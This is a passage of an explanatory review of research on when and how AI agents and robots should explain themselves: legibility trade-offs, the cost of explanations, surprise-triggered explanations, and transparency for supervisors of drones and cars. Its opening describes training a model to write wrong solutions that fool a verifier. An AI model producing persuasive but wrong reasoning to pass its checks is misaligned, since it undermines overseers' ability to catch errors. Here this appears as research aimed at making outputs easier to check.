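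Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, its solutions became long and strange, and people with 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate. The team then trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was right. They trained the large model in two roles, rewarding it in one for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and in the other for wrong solutions that did. Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool. The correct solutions ended up as easy for people to check as they had been before training, and the model solved more problems than at the start, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax, and Kim and Lee (2026),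 in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the two models' accuracies as 60% and 80%.

Kim and Lee's remedy is to use two models. One learns only to solve the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check. The solver got 57.0% right alone and 56.9% with the translator, while a single model trained for both got 22.3%. These were much weaker models than Kirchner and colleagues used, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator preserves only the solver's answer, so its text justifies that answer but may not faithfully explain how the solver reached it. The method avoids nearly all of the loss of accuracy, but every answer now needs a second piece of writing.

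Training for faithfulness has reduced accuracy by less. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, rewarded a model when other models, given only the first part of its reasoning, reached the same answer. They put hints into questions and counted how often a model that changed its answer gave the hint as the reason. That rate rose by about four percentage points, but accuracy fell by 3.2 points in one model and 2.2 in another. Adding a separate round of training on correct answers raised accuracy above its starting level and kept part of the gain in faithfulness. The combined method was still about 1 and 1.5 points less accurate on average than training the same models for accuracy alone.

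Making a language model's reasoning legible lowers its accuracy, by an amount that depends on the method. The loss in these experiments ranges from almost nothing to 20 points or more, and the best recent methods are near the low end. All the experiments used mathematics and logic problems, and an agent that has to act over many steps might lose more or less. Performance and legibility also conflict when nobody trains for legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) covers 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, and those from the best performers were among the least useful to weaker models trying to finish the same task.

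### What an explanation gives away

An explanation can reveal things that someone has good reason to keep private. A bank that explains exactly how it spots fraud teaches criminals how to avoid detection, and a search engine that explains its rankings helps websites cheat. Companies also lose trade secrets if they have to publish source code, even though the code often explains little about a system that learned from data.

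Keeping the records needed for an explanation can do harm even if nobody asks for one. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* describes airport gates that compare a traveller's face with their passport. European data protection rules generally require the operator not to keep personal data from the check. As a result, a traveller whom the gate turns away cannot find out why, and researchers cannot easily test whether the gates fail more often for people with darker skin. Keeping the data would solve both problems but create a store of faces that someone could steal or misuse.

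### Costs paid once and costs paid every time

Design work costs the same whether the agent acts ten times or a million times. If K is the one-off cost, the value of explaining n similar actions is

n × [p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·B − c] − K

Suppose a software agent approves $20 refunds and 2% of them are wrong. As in the ordering example, an explanation makes a clerk 30 percentage points more likely to stop a wrong refund and 1 point more likely to stop a right one. Wrongly stopping a refund costs $1 to fix. Each explanation is then worth about 11 cents before its own costs. If the clerk's time costs $60 an hour, that covers less than seven seconds of reading. A summary that takes a minute to read loses about 90 cents per refund on average, so the total loss grows as the agent handles more refunds.

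Now suppose the company spends $4,000 on a display that gives the reason in one line, which takes three seconds to read. If the line works as well as the full summary, which the company would have to test, the company gains about 6 cents per explanation. After the $4,000 is subtracted, it loses about $3,400 over 10,000 refunds, breaks even at around 67,000, and gains about $2,000 over 100,000.

Robot designers make the same kind of trade-off. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) describes how reasoning in text adds a delay at every step, which builds up over a long task, and moves all of the reasoning into training. The robot then runs at full speed but no longer writes any reasoning that a person could read.

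Restricting an agent to a design people can understand can add a cost to every decision, so that cost doesn't belong in K, even though the company chooses the design only once. If such a design makes the refund agent wrong 3% of the time instead of 2%, the extra mistakes cost up to 20 cents per refund, nearly twice what the explanation was worth. When an agent makes many small decisions, losing one percentage point of accuracy can cost more than the explanation saves.

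## When people want an explanation

If an agent explained every step, it would take up more of its user's time than most of the steps are worth, so designers need a rule for choosing which steps to explain. One possible rule is to explain whatever the user would have asked about.

People tend to ask for an explanation when something they expected doesn't happen. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things to each other, cites the psychologist Fritz Heider, who held that people look for explanations to form a stable picture of someone or something and use it for prediction and control. When the kitchen robot goes to the dishwasher instead of the table, the person's prediction fails, and they can no longer tell what the robot will do next. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues that people who generally trust a household robot will mostly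 ask for an explanation when it surprises them, and that they want to know why it didn't do what they expected.

### Surprise in the kitchen

Wang and colleagues tested this idea with 33 volunteers from several universities. Each volunteer saw a still picture of a robot in a kitchen and read at least three of six short scenarios, in which the robot received a household task and then did something odd. After each scenario, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six possible explanations.

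Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) by 3.30 (95% interval 1.93 to 5.62). The fitted model's odds are 0.22 when its surprise variable is zero. If it used the ratings as people gave them, about 42% of people who were "not at all surprised" (a rating of 1) would want an explanation, rising to 71% at a rating of 2, 89% at 3 and 99% at 5.

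The direction of this result is easy to believe, but its size is less certain. The same people answered several times, and the model doesn't account for that, so the true interval is probably wider. Someone who has just said they were extremely surprised may also feel they should want an explanation. And since every scenario contained an action that was probably unexpected, the survey can't show how often people want explanations of ordinary ones.

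The usefulness ratings differed far more than the length of the explanations would suggest:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The circumstances that decided the action | 4.38 |
| Those circumstances and a redundant further step | 4.06 |
| A long account of what the robot currently believed | 3.88 |
| A long account of what it currently intended | 3.34 |
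| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action | 1.53 |

The two shortest kinds of explanation did worst. Someone watching the robot go to the dishwasher learns nothing from "I am going to the dishwasher", and they already know the goal because they set it. Adding a redundant step to the best explanation lowered its score by only about a third of a point. Designers who shorten explanations may therefore remove the useful part.

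### An algorithm that looks for surprise

Wang and colleagues turned the finding into an algorithm. For each action a, the robot keeps a set N(a) of the actions that the person expects to come next. When the robot adopts a plan, it checks each pair of consecutive actions. If the second action is not in the set for the first, the robot marks it for explanation and adds it to the set, because it assumes the person will expect that action next time.

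Suppose the sets start with the five-step plan that the person in the kitchen had in mind: table, cups, dishwasher, door, load. The robot's six-step plan then gives this result:

| Last step | Expected next | Actual next | Explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the order | Go to the table | Go to the dishwasher | Yes |
| Go to the dishwasher | Open the door | Open the door | No |
| Open the door | Load the cups | Go to the table | Yes |
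| Go to the table | Pick up the cups | Pick up the cups | No |
| Pick up the cups | Go to the dishwasher | Go to the dishwasher | No |
| Go to the dishwasher | Open the door | Load the cups | Yes |

In the first row, the person's order counts as a step. The published algorithm compares each action only with the one before it in the plan, so it never checks the first action, which is the surprising one here.

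Only the first of the three explanations is much use. If the robot has already said that it will open the door and come back for the cups, people will expect it to go to the table. The third explanation is for putting cups in a dishwasher, which people would expect anyway. The algorithm includes it because the set for "go to the dishwasher" contains only "open the door", and it doesn't take into account that the door is already open.

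On the second evening the robot carries out all six steps without explaining any of them. If the sets had started empty, it would have explained every step on the first evening and none on the second. A robot can also keep separate sets for different people, since someone who didn't hear the order may wonder why the robot has come into the kitchen.

A second algorithm writes the explanation by gathering the conditions behind the current plan and the larger plans it belongs to, then finding the next action that will change one of those conditions. For the trip to the dishwasher, it gives the explanation that the door is closed and the robot intends to open it. This leaves out that the robot's hands will be full once it fetches the cups, which is why it has to open the door first.

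The larger problem is that the algorithm learns which action follows which, but not why. If somebody has already opened the dishwasher on the third evening and the robot still goes there first, the algorithm triggers no explanation, because it has learned that step.

An expected action can also be dangerous. Suppose the robot wipes the table every evening, but tonight the usual spray has run out, so it uses oven cleaner. The next action is still "wipe the table", so the robot gives no explanation, and the family eats breakfast at a table with oven cleaner residue on it. If the robot had said "I'm using the other bottle because the spray is empty", someone could have stopped it. The trigger is based on what the person expects. It doesn't account for the chance of a mistake or the loss it would cause, which other triggers try to calculate. Wang and colleagues tested their prototype in a simulated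 household and left trials with real robots and a broader range of users for later.

### Drivers who disagree

Surprise may also explain a puzzling result in the driving study by Shen and colleagues, in which 18 viewers rated how much each of 38 clips needed an explanation. The researchers expected the need to rise when the car slowed down. They labelled the clips by what happened in them and correlated each label with the ratings. Near-crashes had the highest correlation (0.18), followed by changing lanes or merging (0.12), slowing down (0.11) and parking (0.10). Stop signs had the lowest (0.01), even though a car slows down at every one.

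Passengers expect a car to slow at a stop sign. Shen and colleagues suggest that the need for an explanation may depend on how far an event differs from what the passenger expects, but they didn't measure expectations and left the idea for later work.

None of the correlations is strong. Whether a clip showed a near-crash had a correlation of 0.18 with ratings, which accounts for about 3% of their variation. The correlations for viewers' own traits were similar or weaker, at 0.19 for how attentively they watched, −0.14 for being an aggressive driver and 0.05 for getting motion sick.

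The team also had five annotators mark the moment in each of 1,103 clips that called for an explanation and score how strongly it did. They then trained a neural network to predict, from four seconds of video, whether an explanation was needed. They measured it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random clip that needs an explanation above a random clip that doesn't. The network scored 0.63, 0.64 and 0.68 as they raised the threshold for needing one. Random guessing scored 0.58, 0.54 and 0.54 in their tests. It should score 0.50, so chance alone moved the baseline by as much as 0.08, more than the network's smallest gain of 0.05.

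The 18 people disagreed so much that the average rating for any one clip is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way. The lowest-rated and highest-rated clips differ by about 6 points, so some driving situations do call for explanations more than others, at least among people like these. The evidence for how the situations rank is much weaker. If the 38 clips are the right unit of comparison, a correlation would have to reach about 0.32 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of them does.

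The agreement about near-crashes has some support elsewhere. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes a study on real roads in which people preferred explanations in risky traffic to a continuous commentary. In Hamid, Li and Liang's *When2Talk* (2026), 41 people in a simulated self-driving car felt less interrupted when the car's voice sometimes waited or said nothing than when it announced every event, although their trust was no different.

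### Failures and routine successes

When a robot fails, people may want more than an explanation of what surprised them. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, Han and Yanco (2020) report an online experiment in which 372 people watched a video of a robot that someone had asked to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of reach, but the researchers didn't tell viewers this. In some versions the robot did nothing. In others it looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. Each version came with and without a shake of the robot's head, making six in all.

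Viewers wanted an explanation in all six cases. The researchers had meant the gestures to hint that the cup was out of reach, but viewers took the headshake as disobedience and couldn't tell what the arm movement was for, so the gestures gave the robot more to explain.

Han and Yanco then sorted the reasons that people wrote in their own words, allowing up to four for each answer:

- 98 people (26.3%) said the robot hadn't done what they expected.
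- 82 (22%) wanted to know whether it would do the task, would do it correctly, or was able to do it at all.
- 53 (14.3%) said an explanation would help them understand the robot better.
- 43 (11.6%) wanted to fix the robot or get it fixed.
- 21 (5.6%) wanted to correct something they themselves had done.

Surprise was the most common reason, yet nearly three-quarters of the viewers didn't mention it. Many of them wanted to know what they could rely on the robot for, or what to do next. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) reports a similar difference. When a robot did something unexpected that wasn't a failure, participants wanted to understand how it saw the world, but after a failure they wanted to repair or reprogram it. A trigger based on surprise would fire in both cases, but they need different explanations. Someone who could push a cup closer to the robot would get more use from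 "The cup is 10 centimetres beyond my reach" than from an account of how the robot plans its arm movements.

Every video in the handover study showed a failure, so the study can't show whether people want explanations less when things go well. *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024) includes that comparison. In this preregistered study, 186 people watched 16 videos and then indicated whether and how they wanted the robot to communicate. The video file names listed in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024) show seven kinds of situation: errors, things the robot couldn't do, uncertainty, breaches of social norms, clumsy choices of path or grasp, unforeseen circumstances, and ordinary success.

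People rated an explanation of the robot's behaviour among the two best responses in every kind of situation except ordinary success. Other responses, such as an apology or a request for help, suited a much narrower range of situations. This is the best evidence here that demand for explanations depends on the situation, and it supports leaving routine successes unexplained. But the ratings show only that people preferred an explanation to most of the alternatives offered, and these people didn't have to listen to one every day.

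Wachowiak and colleagues found no significant link between people's preferences and their individual traits, including general attitude to robots. This seems to conflict with the gap Shen and colleagues found between aggressive and cautious drivers. The robot study had ten times as many participants, so its result deserves more weight, but driving style may also affect preferences in a car more than general attitude to robots does in a kitchen.

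### Noticing the need while the agent runs

These studies asked people about situations that the researchers had chosen. A working agent has to detect such situations itself and can't just wait for a question. Krause and Vossen (2020), in *When to explain*, observe that many earlier studies relied on people asking. Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose a loop of four phases (monitor, analyse, build and explain), which they adapted from an IBM design for software that adjusts itself.

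The main example is a road that narrows at roadworks. Cars register with a controller, which tells each one to pass or stop. A driver whose lane is clear gets the order to stop and can't see why.

1. In the monitoring phase, the system records the car's lane and the controller's answer. In general it could also record sensor readings, past commands and even the user's facial expression.
2. In the analysis phase, it checks whether anything needs explaining. Here the trigger is a single combination: a car in the clear lane and an order to stop. Other triggers could be a question from the user, behaviour unlike what the system has done before, or a series of contradictory commands.
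3. In the building phase, it looks for causes in a model of its own behaviour. One version of the model is a tree with "vehicle stops" at the root and possible reasons on the branches, each with a condition that the system can check. Two conditions hold: a car is coming through from the other side, and an emergency vehicle has registered behind it.
4. In the explaining phase, it puts the result into a form that suits the recipient. The driver gets a line on a display, and an engineer might get more detail.

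The loop's test for unusual behaviour resembles the surprise algorithm, and Verena Klös worked on both. The loop compares the system's behaviour with its past behaviour, whereas the algorithm compares it with what a particular person expects. A passenger on their first ride may be baffled by normal behaviour, and the loop would not detect this unless the passenger asked or looked puzzled.

The loop also has trouble with new events. Blumreiter and colleagues describe a self-driving car that makes an emergency manoeuvre because the weather suddenly turns extreme. If the model doesn't contain the manoeuvre, the car can't explain it until a learning component or a human expert adds it to the model. So the car probably can't yet explain the events that surprise people most.

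Seven years later, few such systems existed. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies and found that only 24 concerned systems that explain their behaviour as they run. They describe the loop as largely conceptual, with only a partial prototype, and found no standard way to evaluate such systems.

Another approach is to look for signs that the user needs an explanation. *Identifying Explanation Needs* asked 66 people what they had been doing when they last wanted an explanation from software, and sorted the answers into 17 kinds of behaviour and 8 kinds of system event. People wanted a faulty spreadsheet formula explained as they typed it, but wanted a mistyped password explained only after several attempts. The same research group had also tried body signals such as skin conductance and found them too unreliable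 to use in running software.

Gaze looks more promising. *Predicting When and What to Explain From Multimodal Eye Tracking* tracked people's eyes while they cooked alongside an agent in a virtual kitchen. Gaze patterns differed between moments when the person was confused, when the agent was making a mistake, and when the two were working together successfully. The best model used windows of three to five seconds, and gaze improved its predictions more than data about the task did. The resulting delay of a few seconds is acceptable for cooking but too long for a near-crash.

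### Wanting an explanation and gaining from one

The kitchen, driving and handover studies measured what explanations people wanted or how they rated them. None measured whether an explanation helped anyone do anything better, which is what d stands for in the earlier calculation. Wanting an explanation is an unreliable substitute for that measure, since people tend to accept any explanation that seems to have no downside for them. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) calls this the "why-not mentality", and it may be partly why an estimated 42% of unsurprised people in the kitchen survey still wanted an explanation.

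Asking an open question instead creates another problem, because people have to imagine what they would have wanted. *Identifying Explanation Needs* describes an earlier experiment that avoided both problems by making explanations available everywhere in a program and recording which ones people opened. Opening an explanation took the user some time. But someone had to write an explanation for every part of the program in advance, which is impractical for a large system.

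Even a genuine request for an explanation doesn't show that the answer will help. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the shorter explanations to the full ones, even though neither kind had raised their trust. The viewers in the driving study agreed most about near-crashes, but a passenger in a fully self-driving car can do nothing to prevent one. An explanation might still calm them afterwards or help them decide whether to ride again. With the oven cleaner, nobody wants an explanation, but one sentence would prevent the harm.

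People who want an explanation are more likely to benefit from it when they can act on it. A viewer who learns that the cup is out of reach could move it and ask again, and some people in the handover study wanted an explanation for that kind of reason. But they were watching a video, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have moved the right thing.

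## Explaining intent while a machine is acting

Unlike the viewers of the handover videos, someone supervising a moving drone, vehicle or robot can step in if they learn in time what it is about to do.

Suppose a drone is looking for a missing hiker while a supervisor follows it on a screen several kilometres away. The supervisor expects it to search a ridge, but it turns towards a valley, and they can't tell whether it has changed its plan, lost its way or is avoiding a gust of wind. If the screen shows "Searching the east valley first, then the ridge", the supervisor can predict the drone's next move. They know that a rescue helicopter is about to land in the valley, so they send the drone back to the ridge before the two get close.

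### What has to hold at each step

A message explaining a machine's intent helps only if the supervisor notices it. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) mentions the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona, where the driver, who was using a phone, was unaware of the pedestrian crossing the road and failed to take over. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an "automation conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as the machine becomes more reliable.

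The supervisor also needs enough time to act on the message. If the drone flies at 10 metres per second and the landing zone is 300 metres away, the supervisor has 30 seconds. Reading the message might take 5 seconds, checking the helicopter's schedule 10 and sending a new route 5, which leaves 10 to spare. A supervisor who spends the first 15 seconds dealing with another drone will be 5 seconds too late. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes simulated surveillance missions in which one operator controlled four vehicles. The operator's workload was above the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered most when the operator had to communicate.

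The person also needs the authority to act. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on self-driving cars, distinguishes a passenger, who has no part in the driving, from an "auxiliary driver", who can take part. Both may hear that the car is about to overtake a lorry, but only the auxiliary driver can prevent it.

Finally, the person has to be competent enough to recognise a bad plan and choose a better one. A supervisor might correctly spot a problem with its plan but then send the drone back to a ridge where the wind is too strong for it.

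A message helps only if every step succeeds, so the chances multiply. Suppose the supervisor notices 80% of messages, recognises 70% of the bad plans they read about, has time to respond in 90% of those cases and then chooses a good correction 90% of the time. They would stop about 45% of bad plans (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9). If they would have stopped 10% without messages, the increase in the chance that someone stops a wrong action, d, is 0.35.

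### Three levels of transparency

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The researcher Mica Endsley described these three parts in 1995 as perception, comprehension and projection. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, used them to work out what a machine should show its operator. Their model has three levels, which might look like this for the search drone:

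| Level | Message on the screen | Mistake the supervisor could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current aims and actions | "Searching the east valley, then the ridge" | A helicopter is about to land in the valley |
| 2. Reasoning | "The hiker's phone last connected in the valley" | The phone belongs to someone whom rescuers have already found |
| 3. Expected outcome and uncertainty | "Valley finished in 12 minutes; 60% chance of enough battery for the ridge" | The ridge may go unsearched before dark |

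Each level can reveal a mistake that the others don't. The valley is a sensible place to look if the phone is the hiker's, so a supervisor who sees only the drone's destination has no reason to object. A supervisor who reads "then the ridge" without the 60% may not send anyone else there.

In Endsley's theory the levels build on each other, but Chen and her co-authors treat theirs as separate kinds of information, and an operator doesn't always need all of them. An operator in a hurry may be able to decide from the proposed action and its expected outcome alone. With 30 seconds left, the supervisor would probably do well to skip the reasoning, but might then miss the mistake about the phone.

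Chen and colleagues also list what an operator can do with a machine's plan. If the plan is good, the operator can accept it or wrongly override it. If the plan is bad, the operator can accept it, replace it with a better one, or replace it with another bad one. A transparent display should lead operators to accept more good plans and correct more bad ones. Sometimes it should also lower their trust, for example by making it obvious that a drone keeps misjudging its battery. The aim is calibrated trust, which is high where the machine is reliable and low where it isn't.

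The report predicted that more information would increase the operator's workload, since there is more to read. It suggested that the machine could offset some of this by doing calculations for the operator, such as estimating the chance of success. Otherwise, the search drone's supervisor would have to use the distance, wind and battery level to work out whether the drone could reach the ridge.

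### Operators of unmanned vehicles

The Army laboratory applied the model to simulations of the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot that travels with a group of soldiers, and IMPACT, a planner for several unmanned vehicles. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe one display for the squad robot that covered its current resources, its priorities while following the squad, the effect on its future resources, and the uncertainty about all of these.

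In a later summary of the experiments, Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that operators consistently performed better as the machines became more transparent, and also found them more trustworthy. The model predicts the improvement in performance. The increase in trust is good only if it was warranted. Both results come from the model's own designers.

*Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment in which Hussein and colleagues compared two sources of trust in a simulated swarm of drones. Trust built mainly from seeing the swarm perform reliably made people rely on it more. Trust built from seeing how the swarm worked increased correct rejections, meaning cases where a person turns down a wrong suggestion. For a supervisor whose job is to catch mistakes, correct rejections are the better result.

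Reviews of the research are mostly favourable but disagree about how consistent the benefit is. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir searched three databases for experiments published between 2000 and January 2021, and kept 17 of the 1,714 articles they found. All 17 compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work, about half were military, and eight used the three levels from the Army laboratory. The reviewers concluded that when people respond to a machine's proposals or supervise it, transparency can improve their situation awareness and performance without adding to their workload.

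That conclusion leaves out people who only monitor a machine. The automation conundrum should affect them most, because they have little to do until something goes wrong.

Two earlier reviews, which each covered five experiments and had two in common, were less positive. One found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance, and it noted a possible increase in workload because operators' pupils had widened in one study. The other concluded that the evidence was incomplete or inconclusive. Part of the problem was that research teams had interpreted the three levels differently, so "level 2" in one experiment might not contain the same kind of information as in another.

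The review of 17 experiments is the best of the three because it covers the most evidence and isn't limited to particular models of transparency. But it only sorts results into improvement, decline or no effect, without estimating an average effect size, so a designer can't use it to predict how much a better display would improve performance. The finding of no added workload is also weaker than it sounds, because an experiment with few participants can miss a modest rise, as Sanneman and colleagues nearly did. Results probably also differ between studies partly because some operators needed the extra information and others just had more to read.

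### What a car should say

A driving experiment that Koo and colleagues published in 2015 tested the content of a message more directly. A car took control from the driver and braked suddenly to avoid an obstacle. Before it acted, it told the driver how it was acting ("the car is braking"), why ("obstacle ahead"), or both. According to Avetisyan and colleagues, drivers who heard only how the car was acting drove worst, and they tried to take back control because they did not understand why it had braked. Drivers who heard both messages drove most safely but also had the highest workload.

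Respondents to the kitchen survey found messages that named only the action almost useless. In Koo's experiment, such a message did harm by raising f, the chance that someone stops a correct action. Drivers interfered when the car was braking for a good reason.

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, note that Koo's drivers felt most positive when they heard only the reason for the car's action. They drove most safely when they also heard what the car was doing. A manufacturer that chose its messages from satisfaction surveys would therefore have missed the safest one. This matters for drivers like Koo's, who could interfere with the car, but a pleasant message may be good enough for a passenger who can't.

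Avetisyan and her co-authors tried to settle how much to say by building messages from the levels of situation awareness. They showed 340 people in the United States six videos of a simulated self-driving car and gave them one of three explanations or none:

- Level 1 covered what the car had detected.
- Level 2 added how this influenced the car's behaviour.
- Level 3 added what would happen if the car didn't act that way.

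Some people read the explanations and others both read and heard them. Trust and workload were both highest at level 2. Message length can't be the only cause of the extra workload, since level 3 contained everything in level 2 and more. The researchers suggest that people at level 2 were working to interpret what they had read.

These studies are also hard to compare, partly because they define Level 3 differently. In the Army model, it covers what the machine expects to happen and how sure it is, which could help a supervisor see trouble coming. In this study, it covers what would have happened otherwise, which mainly helps justify the choice the car has made. The participants were also filling in an online survey and rated their workload only once, after all six videos, so the results are weak evidence of the demands on someone who may have to take over.

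### Before or after the action

Du and her co-authors tested timing with 32 people in a driving simulator. The car did all the driving. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, and in each drive the car made three unexpected but reasonable manoeuvres. The drives differed in what the car said:

- In one, it gave a reason seven seconds before acting, such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
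- In another, it gave the reason within a second after acting.
- In a third, it gave the reason, then asked for permission seven seconds later.
- In the last, it said nothing.

People reported the most trust when the explanation came before the action, significantly more than with silence (p = 0.013), an explanation afterwards (p = 0.018) or a request for permission (p = 0.04). Explaining was not enough on its own, since average trust across the two drives with explanations was not significantly higher than with silence (p = 0.48). Anxiety and workload did not differ reliably between the four drives.

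Seven seconds is a long warning on the road, since a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers almost 200 metres in that time. The warning gives a person time to expect the manoeuvre, so it doesn't startle them, while an explanation afterwards can only account for the surprise.

Other work gives the finding some support, though less than it might seem. Du's team reviewed four earlier studies. People's attitudes to the car improved in the three where it gave its explanation before acting. In the fourth, by Körber and colleagues, the car gave its explanation after asking the driver to take over. People understood the reasons better, but their trust didn't rise significantly. Avetisyan's paper also cites an earlier study led by Haspiel, in which explanations before the action produced more trust than explanations afterwards. Haspiel is also the second author of Du's paper, so the two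 studies are not independent.

A flaw in the experiment is that some of the extra trust in the drive with advance explanations might come from a calmer drive. The researchers gave each drive one event involving another driver, one involving a police car and one change of route, but the events themselves differed. In the drive with advance explanations, the car slowed down for a wide vehicle and stopped for an approaching police car. In the drive with explanations afterwards, it changed lanes around a truck that had stopped abruptly and again for a police car on the shoulder.

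People rated the car that asked permission as less intelligent than the one that explained itself and went ahead (p = 0.04), but when they ranked the four drives by trust at the end, they put the two about level. Asking permission might be safer, since it gives the person both time and authority. The experiment couldn't measure that benefit because there were no unreasonable manoeuvres to refuse.

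### At every moment or only at critical ones

A car that explained every movement in advance would be giving explanations throughout the journey. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* cites Koo's work to warn that constant explanations can overload drivers and distract them from their main task. It suggests alerts when the car starts to act by itself, when conditions change a lot, when a sensor fails or when the driver has to take over.

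Kim and colleagues (2023) ran the road study in which people preferred explanations in risky traffic, with a researcher playing the part of the automation. They also found that people trusted the car more when the windscreen showed a map of the objects the car had identified. The two findings are consistent if passengers can look at a map when they want to but can't ignore a voice.

People outside the car also benefit from knowing what it intends to do, and they can often do more with that information than the passengers can. Waymo's self-driving cars have a roof display that shows pedestrians in front that the car is giving way to them and shows drivers behind why it has stopped. A pedestrian who sees the display can decide whether to cross, and a driver behind has a reason not to overtake.

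Passengers may also ask questions, and *Incorporating Explanations* found a risk in answering them. It tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on five traffic scenes. The model gave apparently correct answers to ordinary questions, but wrong ones when a question assumed something false, such as asking why the car was turning left when it was turning right. A newer model might do better. The failure matters because a passenger who asks such a question has misunderstood the situation and needs a correction.

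### A search robot that explains always, on request or never

Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, studied whether a robot should offer explanations or wait for questions. Sixty people, with an average age of 22, each worked with a robot in a collapsed building simulated in Minecraft. The robot searched the rooms while the participant watched through its camera and marked victims and structural damage on a paper map. The two exchanged text messages, and a hidden researcher controlled the robot.

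The robot agreed a route with the participant beforehand but had to depart from it. In each of two 20-minute missions, debris blocked its way four times and holes in the walls gave it a new way through four times. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 15:

- The robot always explained why it had left the route, and answered further questions.
- The robot explained only if the participant asked.
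- The robot explained only if asked, but the participant had practised starting conversations with it. The researchers added this group because people in a trial run rarely asked anything.
- The robot never explained and replied to requests with "sorry, I am unable to help you with that."

The researchers expected the robot that always explained to do best, because people would only have to notice its explanations and take them in. Asking takes more effort, since a person also has to realise what they need to know, phrase the question, send it and watch for the answer.

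The groups did not differ reliably in the share of victims they identified (p = 0.73), the accuracy of their maps (p = 0.14), their workload (p = 0.42) or their trust in the robot. The group that always got explanations drew more accurate maps than the group that had practised asking (p = 0.02), but not than the group that never got them. With six pairs of groups to compare, one result at that level is weak evidence. Practice made people ask more often where the robot was and what it had found, but not why it had done something.

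Chiou's team nevertheless recommends a moderate amount of explanation, because in a second analysis, which ignored the groups, performance and map accuracy were both best for participants who received a middling number of explanations. If the fitted curves use raw counts, they peak at about one explanation per mission. But the analysis counted only answers to "why" questions, so it missed the explanations that the robot volunteered. People who are lost may also ask more questions, so the questions may result from a bad mission rather than cause it. The recommendation is reasonable, but the experiment provides little support for it.

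The lack of difference between the groups is easier to interpret. In all four, including the one that got no explanations, the robot announced its next room with messages such as "205 is next", so the experiment tested only whether adding reasons to a statement of intent helped. Participants could often see the reason themselves because the camera showed the blocked door. The robot also made no mistakes, so explanations could not help participants catch a bad plan. The group that always got explanations had the least experience of Minecraft (3.3 on a scale from 0 to 7, against 5.7 for the group that could ask), which may have hidden a small benefit.

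Chiou and colleagues suspect that explanations matter more when the person's and the robot's goals might differ. Hunt (2025) created such a situation in *When Robots Say No*, where 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at some point declined to help them straight away. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over the rest of the game when the robot had explained. Measuring trust only at the moment of refusal would have missed this benefit.

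The refusal differs from the blocked door because a player elsewhere in the building can't see what the robot is dealing with. To that player, a refusal could mean that the robot has found something more urgent or that it isn't cooperating. But the result concerns trust, not whether the explanation helped anyone fight the fire better or overrule a robot that was wrong to refuse.

### The trade-off behind a route

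*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that a stated reason can help people catch a bad plan. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of planning when the results of actions are uncertain.) In the paper, a robot has to deliver a package inside a building while trying to minimise travel time, the expected number of collisions, and intrusion on people whose offices it passes. Its planner weights each of these and chooses the route with the lowest weighted total.

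If the robot weighs its goals differently from the user, it will choose a route that is best by its own calculation but wrong for the user. The user can't see this from the map, because a route that avoids private offices looks sensible whatever they care about. To expose the difference, the planner takes each goal in turn and looks for the best route that does better on that goal by a set margin. It then states what the robot would gain and lose by switching to that route.

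*Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) gives the example of a robot explaining its choice of route. The chosen route takes 5 minutes, has 0.2 expected collisions and is somewhat intrusive. Another route takes 4 minutes but has 0.4 expected collisions and is very intrusive. The robot says it rejected the second route because the time saved is not worth the extra collisions and intrusion.

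The user can check that judgement against their own values. Suppose they would pay $1 to save a second and $200 to avoid a collision. The faster route saves $60 of time and adds $40 of expected collisions, so it is $20 better, not counting the intrusion. If they would pay less than $20 to avoid passing all those offices, the robot has chosen the wrong route. The user could not make this comparison without the second route.

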